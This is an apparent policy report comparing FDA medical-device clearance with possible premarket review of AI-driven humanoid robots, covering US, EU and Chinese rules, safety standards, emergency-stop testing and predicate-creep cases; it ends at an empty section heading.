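# Premarket review of general-purpose robots: lessons from medical device clearance and approval

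## Medical device review and general-purpose robots: the basics

Premarket review is an examination that a product must pass before its maker may sell it. A regulator or an independent body appointed by the state carries it out. Most countries require it for new medicines and airliners, and for many medical devices, which range from bandages to pacemakers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) that more than 190,000 distinct devices were in use in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees them. Most ordinary goods do not need premarket review. A kettle maker, for example, must obey safety law but can sell the kettle without prior approval, and the state steps in later if something goes wrong.

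A general-purpose robot is a mobile robot with arms or hands that its maker sells for many tasks without listing each one. It is run by a learned model, which is software that gets its behaviour from training data instead of hand-written rules. A few of these robots have reached private homes. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, argued that the United States should assess them before sale, and called FDA's approach to software that changes over time a "directly transferable model". Whether that approach transfers to robots depends a good deal on what FDA needs to know about a product before it can start a review.

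### Permission before sale, or lawsuits after it

A state can reduce accidents by setting conditions in advance, and premarket review is one of the strictest. It can also allow the product to be sold and make the maker pay when someone gets hurt. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four considerations that affect the choice: whether the maker or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the maker could pay in full for the harm, whether the maker might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

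A maker that understands its product better than any official does, and expects to pay for every injury, has good reason to take sensible precautions without being required to. That incentive breaks down if the damages would exceed everything the company owns, or if victims cannot show what hurt them. Lawsuits are therefore a poor safeguard for implanted heart devices. Patients cannot inspect the device and may be unable to tell whether it or their heart is failing, and many people may already have the device by the time a pattern shows up in court.

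In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack knowledge of the risk, and the threat of damages is weaker when those who cause harm might escape suit or be unable to pay. US law departs from this approach for devices that have passed FDA's most demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which the Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* discusses, the Supreme Court largely closed off state product liability suits over these devices, leaving less of a backstop if the reviewer makes a mistake.

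*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) used FDA records, patents and health insurance claims to compare established device types that FDA had deregulated with types it had not. After deregulation, more firms entered, new technologies increased in number and quality, and severe adverse events (serious harms associated with a device) did not rise. These events fell for mature technologies and where makers faced more liability. Rogers interprets this as a sign that technical standards and liability had taken over the role of premarket review. The findings are an argument against reviewing everything. But the study covers device types with a track record, which general-purpose robots mostly lack, so it is better evidence on when a regulator might relax a review than on whether to begin with one.

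Some of Shavell's considerations favour liability for robots, and others count against it. Makers surely know more about their machines than any agency does at present, which favours liability. But Ingold asks who would answer for an injury in the home: the hardware maker, the developer of the model, the company that combined the two, or the owner who gave a vague command. If each can blame the others, the threat of a lawsuit deters them less. A small or foreign maker may also have too few assets within a court's reach to pay for a serious injury.

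### Device classes and the three routes to market

Congress created the present system of medical device review with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The law sorts devices into three classes by how much regulatory control it takes to assure that they are safe and effective.

Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, present minimal potential for harm and make up 47 percent of all devices. Most of them need no premarket review, though FDA gives the share as 95 percent on one page and 74 percent on another. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, make up 43 percent. Class III devices, such as implantable pacemakers, make up the remaining 10 percent. They usually sustain life, are implanted or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

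Higher device classes carry more requirements. Every device is subject to general controls, the baseline requirements of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, Class II devices are also subject to special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device, such as a particular test or label warning. Class III devices need general controls and premarket approval.

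Three routes to market matter for robots:

- **510(k) clearance** takes its name from a section of the Act. The maker compares its device with an older, legally marketed one, the predicate, and must show substantial equivalence: the same intended use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new kind of safety question and have data behind them. In FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the agency puts the usual decision time at 90 days and says that it does not typically inspect the factory first.
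- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but whose risk is low or moderate. The maker must show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once FDA grants the request, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, other makers can use the device as a predicate.
- **Premarket approval (PMA)** is the route for Class III devices, and FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes it as the most stringent type of application. Comparison with an older product is not enough. The maker has to supply valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use.

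The FDA "clears" a device under 510(k) and "approves" one under PMA. *The FDA's medical device approval process* (Medical Economics, 2026) cautions physicians against treating the two as the same, because a cleared device may have little or no clinical data supporting it.

Clearance is also far more common than premarket approval (PMA). In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted 28,246 clearances and 310 premarket approvals from 2008 to 2017, an average of 2,825 a year against 31. They left out supplements, which are applications to change an already approved device, so the count understates FDA's work under PMA. Someone who proposes to "regulate robots like medical devices" could mean either of these two very different processes, but device makers typically go through clearance, the lighter one.

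### Recall classes, which run the other way

When a device on the market turns out to be defective or a risk to health, its maker usually recalls it. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* distinguishes a removal, which takes the device away from where people use or sell it, from a correction, which fixes the problem where the device is. A correction can be a repair, a new label or a changed setting. A software fix sent to robots in people's homes would resemble a correction more than a removal.

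FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is, with Class I the most dangerous. GAO warns readers that device classes use the same numerals in the opposite order, with Class I the lowest risk. The table compares the two scales, using FDA's examples of devices and GAO's examples of recalls.

| Class | As a device class | As a recall class |
|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest risk: elastic bandage | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death: blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart |
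| II | Moderate risk: powered wheelchair | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm: joint replacement parts in defective bags that exposed them to oxidation |
| III | Highest risk: implantable pacemaker | Harm unlikely: a breathing circuit whose packaging carried the wrong expiry date |

A device's class and a recall's class are separate judgements. A powered wheelchair is a Class II device, but a recall over a brake fault that had a reasonable chance of killing the user would be Class I. Manufacturers began all 3,934 device recalls that GAO counted for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. FDA can order a recall but has not done so since 1992.

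### What a general-purpose robot is

The US company Figure AI placed its humanoid robot, the Figure 03, in homes in late 2025 for alpha testing, an early trial of an unfinished product. By Ingold's account, it has hands with 16 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), touch sensors that detect a force of three grams, roughly the weight of a small coin, and foam padding on its limbs. It charges wirelessly and takes commands in everyday language. A few months earlier, the Chinese company Unitree had begun shipping a cheaper humanoid, the R1. Ingold calls it home-capable and gives its March 2026 price as $4,900. Home robots also have cameras, microphones and navigation sensors, and connect to the internet.

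These machines are candidates for general-purpose work because of their software, in particular a type of learned model called a vision-language-action model. Nvidia's GR00T N models and Figure's Helix are examples. The model takes in camera images, an instruction such as "clear the table", and usually some readings of the robot's joint positions. It outputs targets for the joints over the next moment. The robot moves, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or has failed. Developers typically start with a network trained on large amounts of text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering.

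Because nobody writes a rule for picking up a cup, a reviewer has no finite list of programmed motions to check. The robot can attempt a cup it has never encountered, in a kitchen where nobody has tested it. Makers also update the model over the network, so a robot that passed an examination in March may behave differently in June, even though its motors and sensors are the same. Ingold adds that the Figure 03 can learn in real time. If so, its behaviour could also change between updates.

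The term "general-purpose" describes what the maker offers and intends better than what the robot can reliably do. The International Federation of Robotics' *Humanoid Robots* (2025) described general-purpose robots as the vision behind humanoids. A year later, the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reported that most current applications remained specialised and often required teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. A reviewer would therefore have to ask whether a good demonstration showed the model's skill or the operator's.

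The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a small base. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids, taller than 140 centimetres, sold worldwide in 2025 for commercial and professional work. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites the market research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a somewhat lower count for the same months. The federation's total excludes smaller humanoids and those for research and entertainment, so its narrower definition may explain part of the apparent jump from 7,000.

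China's share is also uncertain. It is 95 percent in Koetsier's report and 77.9 percent in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), although both draw on IDC. Perhaps one figure describes where the makers are based and the other where the robots went. On either figure, a person in Ohio injured by a humanoid could well have to sue a company in China.

These figures all count robots sold or shipped, not robots in use. The International Federation of Robotics estimates that the number of factory robots in operation reached 5 million in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). The humanoid figures don't support a similar estimate, because a robot stored in a laboratory counts the same as one that works all day beside people. They also don't show how many general-purpose robots there are, since not every humanoid is general-purpose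 and a general-purpose robot doesn't need legs. The shipment totals therefore indicate scale but cannot measure exposure, the amount of use against which an analyst would compare the number of injuries.

### No stated purpose and no older product

FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* says the agency has established classifications for about 1,700 generic types of device, and that a device's class depends on its intended use and its risk. A scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue. If the label adds that the scalpel is for making incisions in the cornea, the intended use is narrower, and the reviewer knows which eyes, surgeons and injuries to consider.

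The equivalent claim for a home robot might be "helps around the house". Ingold expects that by 2030 such robots will fold laundry, load dishwashers and assist elderly relatives. A robot that folds a towel badly does little harm, but if it loses its grip while helping someone out of the bath, that person could break a hip. Separate devices for these two tasks could belong in different classes, but here one machine does both, and the owner chooses the task. The maker could state a narrow purpose, which might work for the specialised jobs that most humanoids do today, but not once customers are paying for tasks that the maker hasn't listed.

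Finding a predicate is also hard. A robot vacuum cleaner works in the home but cannot handle objects. A factory arm is strong enough, but its job is usually fixed and the people around it are trained workers, not small children. A powered wheelchair moves through the home, but a person steers it. A 510(k) submission requires a predicate with the same intended use as the new device, and none of these machines has the same intended use as a general-purpose robot. De Novo classification and PMA do not require a predicate, but under both FDA still judges whether the device is safe and effective for its intended use. A maker that cannot say what its robot is for would therefore have difficulty on all three routes.

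## Establishing which rules a general-purpose robot already has to meet

FDA has no authority over a robot unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so most general-purpose robots fall under other rules. One example is a new humanoid with two legs, two arms and a Wi-Fi connection, built in China, which its maker wants to sell to warehouses and families. As of December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union or China appears to require anyone outside the company to examine whether the whole robot is safe around people before it goes on sale. The European Union comes closest, because from January 2027 an independent body must examine certain safety systems that rely on machine learning.

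### United States: safety after sale, security before it

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) would be responsible for the version sold to families. It can write mandatory standards, ban products and order recalls, and makers must report serious defects to it. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires it to rely on a voluntary industry standard instead of a mandatory one if the voluntary standard would reduce the risk adequately and most makers are likely to follow it. The CPSC does not generally approve products before they go on sale, but an accredited laboratory must test children's products first. That rule would cover a toy robot designed for children of 12 or under, but not a full-size humanoid marketed to their parents.

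The Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. The CPSC can therefore act if the humanoid spills hot oil on someone, but generally not if it films the family and sends the footage to a stranger. Hacking could fall within or outside the agency's authority, because an intruder who can watch through the cameras may also be able to move the arms.

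In the warehouse, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates the employer, not the robot's maker. Employers must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but it requires much of the electrical equipment that people use at work to be certified by a recognised laboratory. This third-party check mainly covers shock and fire, and is little evidence of how a learned model will move a robot's arms. Voluntary standards go further. ANSI/RIA's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2020), for example, sets out requirements for reducing the hazards of mobile robots in industry. A warehouse operator can write such a standard into its purchase contract, but no federal law obliges the maker to follow it.

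The United States does have a premarket rule that would stop this particular humanoid, but its purpose is security. Products that use radio need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which normally checks them for interference. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Equipment on the list cannot receive a new authorisation, according to the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The notice cites an interagency finding that hostile actors could take control of such robots remotely or use them to watch Americans.

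According to the law firm Steptoe, the definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (about two kilograms), operate at a distance from a human supervisor, and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls functions such as navigation. A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 percent of the component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. Robots that an American company assembles in the United States with imported motors could therefore count as foreign-produced, and an FCC (2026) fact sheet confirms that the maker's nationality makes no difference. Even so, Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the measure as widely understood to target Chinese technology.

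A maker can ask the Department of War for an exemption, which the FCC calls a conditional approval. According to Steptoe, the application must cover the company's owners and directors, the origin of every component, and a plan for moving production to the United States. Nothing in that list concerns collision force, falls or injuries, so a robot could pass or fail regardless of how physically safe it is.

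The bar does not apply to anything that FDA classifies as a medical device, including surgical robots and powered wheelchairs. This exemption holds whether FDA cleared the device, approved it, granted it De Novo classification or exempted it from premarket notification. A humanoid maker might try to use the exemption by claiming a medical purpose, such as lifting patients, but it would then have to satisfy FDA about that purpose.

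The bar also does not apply to humanoids that the FCC authorised before July 2026. Their makers can continue to import and sell them, and can send them software updates until at least 1 January 2029.

### European Union: when a maker may assess itself

The Machinery Regulation will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Both rely on conformity assessment, in which the maker, or an independent body where the law requires one, establishes that a product meets the legal requirements. The maker then applies the CE marking, which is its own declaration that the product complies, not government approval.

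The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), may not cover the home version. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. If it also counts as a household appliance, as a dishwasher does, the Machinery Regulation does not apply, and the radio rules generally let the maker assess physical safety itself. The warehouse version would still count as machinery.

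The regulation defines machinery as linked parts "joined together for a specific application". This probably covers the humanoid, since a robot that can do many jobs can presumably do a specific one. But the wording suits a machine with a known job, and the maker will have the same trouble describing the robot's purpose as it would at FDA.

Most machinery makers use internal production control, which means they assess the risks, compile a technical file and declare that the machine complies. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Makers of Part B products can still assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards (European standards the EU recognises for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. Part A products always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The European Parliament's *Regulation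 on machinery products* lists six categories in Part A. Most cover familiar but hazardous workshop equipment, such as vehicle servicing lifts. Part A also includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists procedures that include examining a sample of the product, assessing the maker's quality system and verifying a single unit. If the learned safety system is built into the robot, the notified body has to assess only that system.

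Under the regulation, a safety function is one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A model performs one when it recognises a child in the way and halts the arm, but not when it folds laundry. A maker could therefore avoid the notified body by using a conventional safeguard instead, such as a fixed limit on motor force. That may well be good engineering, because a fixed limit is much easier to test. But it won't stop the robot from handing a toddler a bottle of bleach. That danger comes from the model's choice of action, which the maker may never have designated as a safety function.

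"Self-evolving" is also ambiguous. It could mean only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a robot whose model stays fixed between updates. Intertek (2025) favours a wider reading that includes models trained before sale. Intertek is a certification company and stands to gain from more third-party assessment, but its reading has some logic because a frozen model can be just as hard to predict as one that is still learning. A maker planning a 2027 launch should ask a notified body early how it interprets the term.

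The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added further duties directly, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation adopted in July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act where few of its provisions apply. In exchange, the European Commission must add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, logging and incident reporting. A home humanoid outside the Machinery Regulation could still face the AI Act's high-risk rules directly as radio equipment, which the Omnibus did not move. Those rules also start to apply to such products on 2 August 2028.

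*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) calls the interval a two-year limbo and gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The complaint is fair about the AI-specific duties, which include logging. But safety law still covers AI machinery before 2028 because, as EUROGIP points out, the Machinery Regulation's own essential requirements remain fully applicable.

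The delegated acts are unlikely to send many more robots to a notified body, because the list of AI Act provisions they must reflect omits the article on conformity assessment. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* adds that high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require third-party assessment if the law governing the product lets the maker follow harmonised standards instead.

The Commission could make third-party assessment compulsory for humanoids without a new law by adding them to Part A. A category can be added if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets one of four further conditions. Humanoids seem to meet two of these: a lack of harmonised standards, and uncertainty in existing methods for assessing the risks of new technologies. The Commission must also consider accident data for at least the previous four years, but humanoids have hardly been on the market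 that long.

### China: nine mandatory standards, still at the proposal stage

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites public comment from 3 to 9 December on whether to start work on them. The ministry has not issued finished drafts, so makers cannot yet test robots against the standards.

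The ethics standard has drawn the most attention. According to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026), it would require a robot to disclose that it is a robot the whole time it is on, and to have a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode. Users would have to agree before any intimate contact. Each robot would also carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. The manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard.

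The other eight, which include electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers and data recording, matter more for injuries such as crushed fingers. The ministry is only now proposing a mandatory mechanical safety standard, which is good evidence that China doesn't yet have one specifically for humanoids.

China has voluntary standards for humanoid robots. Its market regulator approved six national standards in 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The one Gasgoo names covers how robots perceive their surroundings, and its GB/T prefix marks it as a recommended standard. A draft plan reported in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028. The science ministry has separately issued ethics guidelines for robot research and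 development, which People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) summarises.

Once a mandatory standard takes effect, Chinese law forbids companies from making, importing or selling products that fail it. This ban does not determine who checks compliance. China requires some products to have China Compulsory Certification (CCC) before sale, and in January 2026 the market regulator moved 16 product types from self-declaration to third-party certification, according to SESEC's *CCC 2026 Updates*. There is no clear sign that CCC covers humanoids as such, though it may cover a part such as the charger. If the nine standards go ahead, adding humanoids to the CCC catalogue would probably do more to create premarket review than the standards themselves.

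### The international standards a maker could use

Self-assessment works best when a good standard exists, because the maker then has specific tests to run and a customer or court can check whether the maker ran them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published or is preparing three standards that come close to covering humanoid robots.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status | Gap for the humanoid |
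|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised in 2025 | Does not address the risks of moving around |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry | 2014 edition; revision listed as unpublished in April 2026 | Does not cover factories and warehouses |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 | Excludes homes and other non-industrial settings |

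Sources disagree about the status of the ISO 13482 revision, perhaps because of how catalogues display it. The entry for the draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), gives a publication date of 22 March 2026 but lists the status as "Not Published". Until ISO publishes the new edition, the standard for home robots is the 2014 edition, which predates vision-language-action models.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is the standard written for robots that could fall over without power. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Since many humanoids still depend on teleoperation, the standard might not cover some of those now at work.

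### The fail-passive gap

Pressing the emergency stop on a factory arm cuts its power, and the arm comes to rest. Machinery safety standards generally treat a machine without power as safe. But a walking humanoid without power falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. To stop safely, it has to remain standing, which requires power, working sensors and balance software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) calls this mismatch the fail-passive gap.

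The team, all from Siemens, built a work cell to find out how much of a humanoid's emergency stop they could assess with existing methods. A Unitree G1 picked up and dropped a one-inch cube in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor enclosed most of the space, and a light curtain, which detects anything that breaks its beams, guarded the open side. If someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller wirelessly commanded the robot to halt and stay upright.

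Ding and colleagues concluded that established methods can assess everything up to the point where the stop command leaves the controller. In support, they cited a conventional Siemens emergency-stop system. Its combined probability of a dangerous failure is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 136 million hours, which meets the highest of five performance levels. That system ends with a pair of switches that cut the power. In the humanoid cell, the robot's own software replaces these switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, and it runs on an onboard computer that is not safety-rated.

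The study shows that the outer part of the cell can be assessed and that the robot's own reaction currently cannot. It did not calculate a failure rate for the outer part of this particular cell, and it did not certify the humanoid or claim to.

The team measured roughly a tenth of a second to detect a person and get the command to the robot, which then took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. The study's worst case of about 1.1 seconds uses the longest measured wireless delay, 39 milliseconds. If the delay reached its configured limit of 192 milliseconds, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

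A standard formula, from ISO 13855, turns stopping time into the distance that must separate the light curtain from the hazard:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed of an approaching person, set at 1.6 metres per second for walking, T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. If T is 1.1 seconds, K × T alone is about 1.8 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. If T is 1.3 seconds, it is about 2.1 metres. The distance is greater still if the robot is walking towards the person.

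The robot can't always shorten this by stopping harder. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly could make it fall.

The researchers also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the G1 came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show much about rare failures. Even if the true chance of a fall were about one in five, 12 trials without a fall would happen roughly 5 to 7 percent of the time. The conventional system's rating depends on failures being many millions of times rarer than that. The researchers left the full stopping-distance tests, and data on false alarms and reliability, to later work.

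A kitchen has no light curtain or conveyor to keep people away from a robot, so a home humanoid would depend almost entirely on the part of the system that Ding and colleagues could not assess. A robot on a wide wheeled base avoids much of this problem because it can usually lose power without tipping over. It may still drop what it is holding. A regulator would have good reason to require more evidence for a legged robot than for a wheeled one.

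The gap may also make the European rules harder to apply. If a maker used machine learning to train the software that keeps its robot upright during an emergency stop, that software arguably performs a safety function. On Intertek's reading, a notified body would have to examine it from January 2027, but the body would have no established way to calculate how often the software fails.

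## Clearing a product by comparing it with an older one

A regulator that used 510(k)-style clearance for humanoids would compare each new robot with one already on sale. That can work if the older robot is reasonably safe and the comparison identifies any differences in the new one.

According to FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency relies partly on its earlier conclusion about the predicate, the older device used for comparison. The maker can therefore describe what the two devices have in common and focus its evidence on the differences.

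### The comparison step by step

The guidance sets out five decisions, which FDA takes in order:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market? It can be a device sold before 28 May 1976 that does not need premarket approval, a device that FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that itself came through 510(k). The law excludes devices that FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. It does not exclude a device merely because its maker recalled it.
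2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? FDA judges this mainly from the proposed label. A plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone and a plate for fractures near its ends have the same intended use, because both hold a broken long bone together. A change counts as a new intended use if it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not, or could make a known one significantly worse.
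3. Do they have the same technology? FDA compares materials, design, energy source and other features, including software. If there is no significant difference, the device is substantially equivalent.
4. Do the differences raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness question? A laser for dissecting embryos fails against a mechanical tool, because heat could damage the embryo and nobody had to consider heat before. A knee implant with a new coating can pass. The reviewer has to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed, but those questions applied to the old coating too.
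5. Do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective? FDA first decides whether the maker's test methods are acceptable, then looks at the results. Laboratory tests are often enough. When FDA wrote the guidance, its main device review office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10 percent of submissions.

A device that fails any of the first four decisions automatically goes into Class III, and its maker needs premarket approval or, if the risk is low enough, De Novo classification. If only the data fall short, the maker can resubmit with better data.

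A device has to get through the first four decisions with a single predicate. FDA does not allow a "split predicate," in which a maker matches its device's purpose to one product and its technology to another product with a different purpose. A maker can sometimes cite extra predicates, for example to combine the tip of one catheter with the outer section of another when both have the same intended use.

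FDA rarely rejects a device when comparing its purpose or technology with those of the older device. According to the guidance, new intended uses account for about 10 percent of decisions against makers, and refusals at the fourth decision are rare.

### Volumes, fees and review times

FDA received 3,966 submissions for 510(k) clearance in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to its *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). By the end of June 2026, it had found 3,234 of these devices substantially equivalent and 143 not, so about 96 percent of those decisions favored the maker. This percentage overstates a typical applicant's chances because it excludes 229 submissions that makers had withdrawn and 157 that FDA had deleted.

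Those decisions took an average of 141 days. FDA had the submission for about 76 of those days and the maker had it for about 66. The agency's 90-day target counts only its own time, so FDA can meet it even when a decision takes nearly five months.

In the first half of 2026, FDA cleared 1,669 devices after an average of about 156 days and approved 23 through PMA after an average of about 599 days, according to an analysis by the investment bank BTIG reported in MedTech Dive (2026). A few very slow cases raised the PMA average, which had been about 402 days a year earlier.

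The fees differ even more. For the year that began in October 2026, FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists $28,653 for a 510(k), $191,020 for a De Novo request and $636,732 for a PMA. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of each. These differences give a maker with a plausible predicate a strong incentive to file a 510(k).

FDA is also under pressure to work faster. It missed its fiscal 2024 goal for total 510(k) decision time, and a draft agreement described by MedTech Dive would lower the goal from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032.

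### How small steps add up: a hip and a mesh

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for a later device, which can then serve as the predicate for another. FDA compares each device with its immediate predicates, not with the first device in the chain. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026), a law review article, calls the accumulation of small changes along such a chain "predicate creep."

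DePuy's ASR XL was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) traced its predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices. Six were immediate predicates, and Kim notes that none of them had the new hip's full combination of functions. Ardaugh and colleagues wrote that many 510(k) predicates have never been assessed for their own safety and effectiveness, and that some have gone out of use because patients did badly with them.

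Ardaugh and colleagues concluded that the ASR hip "was never shown to be safe and effective", as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Data from Australia's joint registry, which follows patients after surgery, showed that after nine months surgeons were already replacing the ASR more often than conventional hips, and the gap then widened sharply. Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed this before the hip was sold. A nine-month trial is feasible, though a small one could have missed the difference.

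Rita Redberg, the study's senior author, said that devices like this should have both PMA, the stricter route, and a randomised trial, in which patients are randomly assigned to get the device or not. She pointed out that PMA does not always involve such a trial (UCSF, 2013).

The mesh that surgeons placed through the vagina to support sagging pelvic organs has a shorter chain of predicates, but the purpose changed along the way. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, the chain began with Mersilene, a polyester mesh for repairing hernias. Mersilene was the predicate for the ProteGen sling, a mesh for the pelvic floor, although nobody had tested Mersilene there. Later pelvic meshes descended from ProteGen, and they stayed on the market after ProteGen left it because of a rising number of complications.

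*The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery* estimates that about 100 synthetic mesh devices followed. In its 1999 guidance, FDA asked mesh makers for the force needed to tear or burst the material, but not for fatigue tests, which show how a material holds up under repeated strain. Little was then known about the strains in the pelvic floor, and a mesh could pass every comparison without anyone having measured those it would have to withstand.

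In 2008, FDA warned doctors about complications from transvaginal mesh. In July 2011, it concluded that harms were significantly more common than expected and that mesh did not relieve symptoms better than conventional surgery, according to *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants*. It then ordered makers to study the devices already in use. In 2016, it moved transvaginal mesh for prolapse from Class II to Class III, about 15 years after clearing the first mesh designed for that purpose.

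Critics choose these two lineages because they ended badly. Most cleared devices have a long chain of earlier devices behind them, so a long chain alone doesn't make a device dangerous. The two cases do show that an untested assumption, such as that a hernia mesh will behave the same way in the pelvis, can pass from one clearance to the next without anyone having to check it.

### What FDA compared the da Vinci robot with

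The da Vinci surgical system is probably the closest thing to a general-purpose robot that FDA has cleared through 510(k). A surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and robotic arms repeat the movements with small instruments inside the patient. FDA cleared it on 11 July 2000 as a Class II device, according to Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instruments, Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instrument Control System*. It was classified under endoscopes and accessories, the same category as the tubes doctors use to look inside the body.

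Da Vinci's stated use was to assist in the accurate control of endoscopic instruments. This describes a function, as "to cut tissue" does for a scalpel. FDA calls indications "tool type" when they specify no disease, patient group or part of the body. Da Vinci's indications named families of operations, but they were still broad.

Intuitive Surgical's *510(k) Summary* (2002) for a later version illustrates how the comparison worked. It describes the working ends of the instruments as "essentially identical in function, size and shape" to those of the predicates (quoted from the copy hosted by Innolitics), and the instruments as standard surgical tools modified for the robot. For evidence of equivalence, it refers to four of the company's earlier submissions, including the one FDA cleared in 2000.

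Comparison with an older product is a sensible way to assess a surgical robot's scissors. If they have the same shape and size as hand-held endoscopic scissors, they will probably cut tissue in the same way. The comparison provides much weaker evidence about the arms, console and software that connect the surgeon's hand to the scissors.

By December 2004, Intuitive Surgical was citing eight earlier da Vinci clearances as predicates for a modification involving curved scissors. Innolitics lists only bench testing as evidence for another clearance, which covered some heart operations. But a new use could require more evidence. For surgery through the mouth, which FDA cleared in 2009, Intuitive supplied a retrospective clinical study from several hospitals.

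Da Vinci shows that a broad tool can be cleared through 510(k), but it is a poor precedent for an autonomous humanoid. A trained surgeon decides what da Vinci does at every moment, so the review could concentrate on whether the instrument followed the surgeon's hand. In an autonomous humanoid, a learned model makes those decisions. Da Vinci is more comparable to a humanoid that a trained operator steers throughout, though an operator in another building may have a worse view than a surgeon in the same room.

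### Recalled predicates and the dispute over 510(k)

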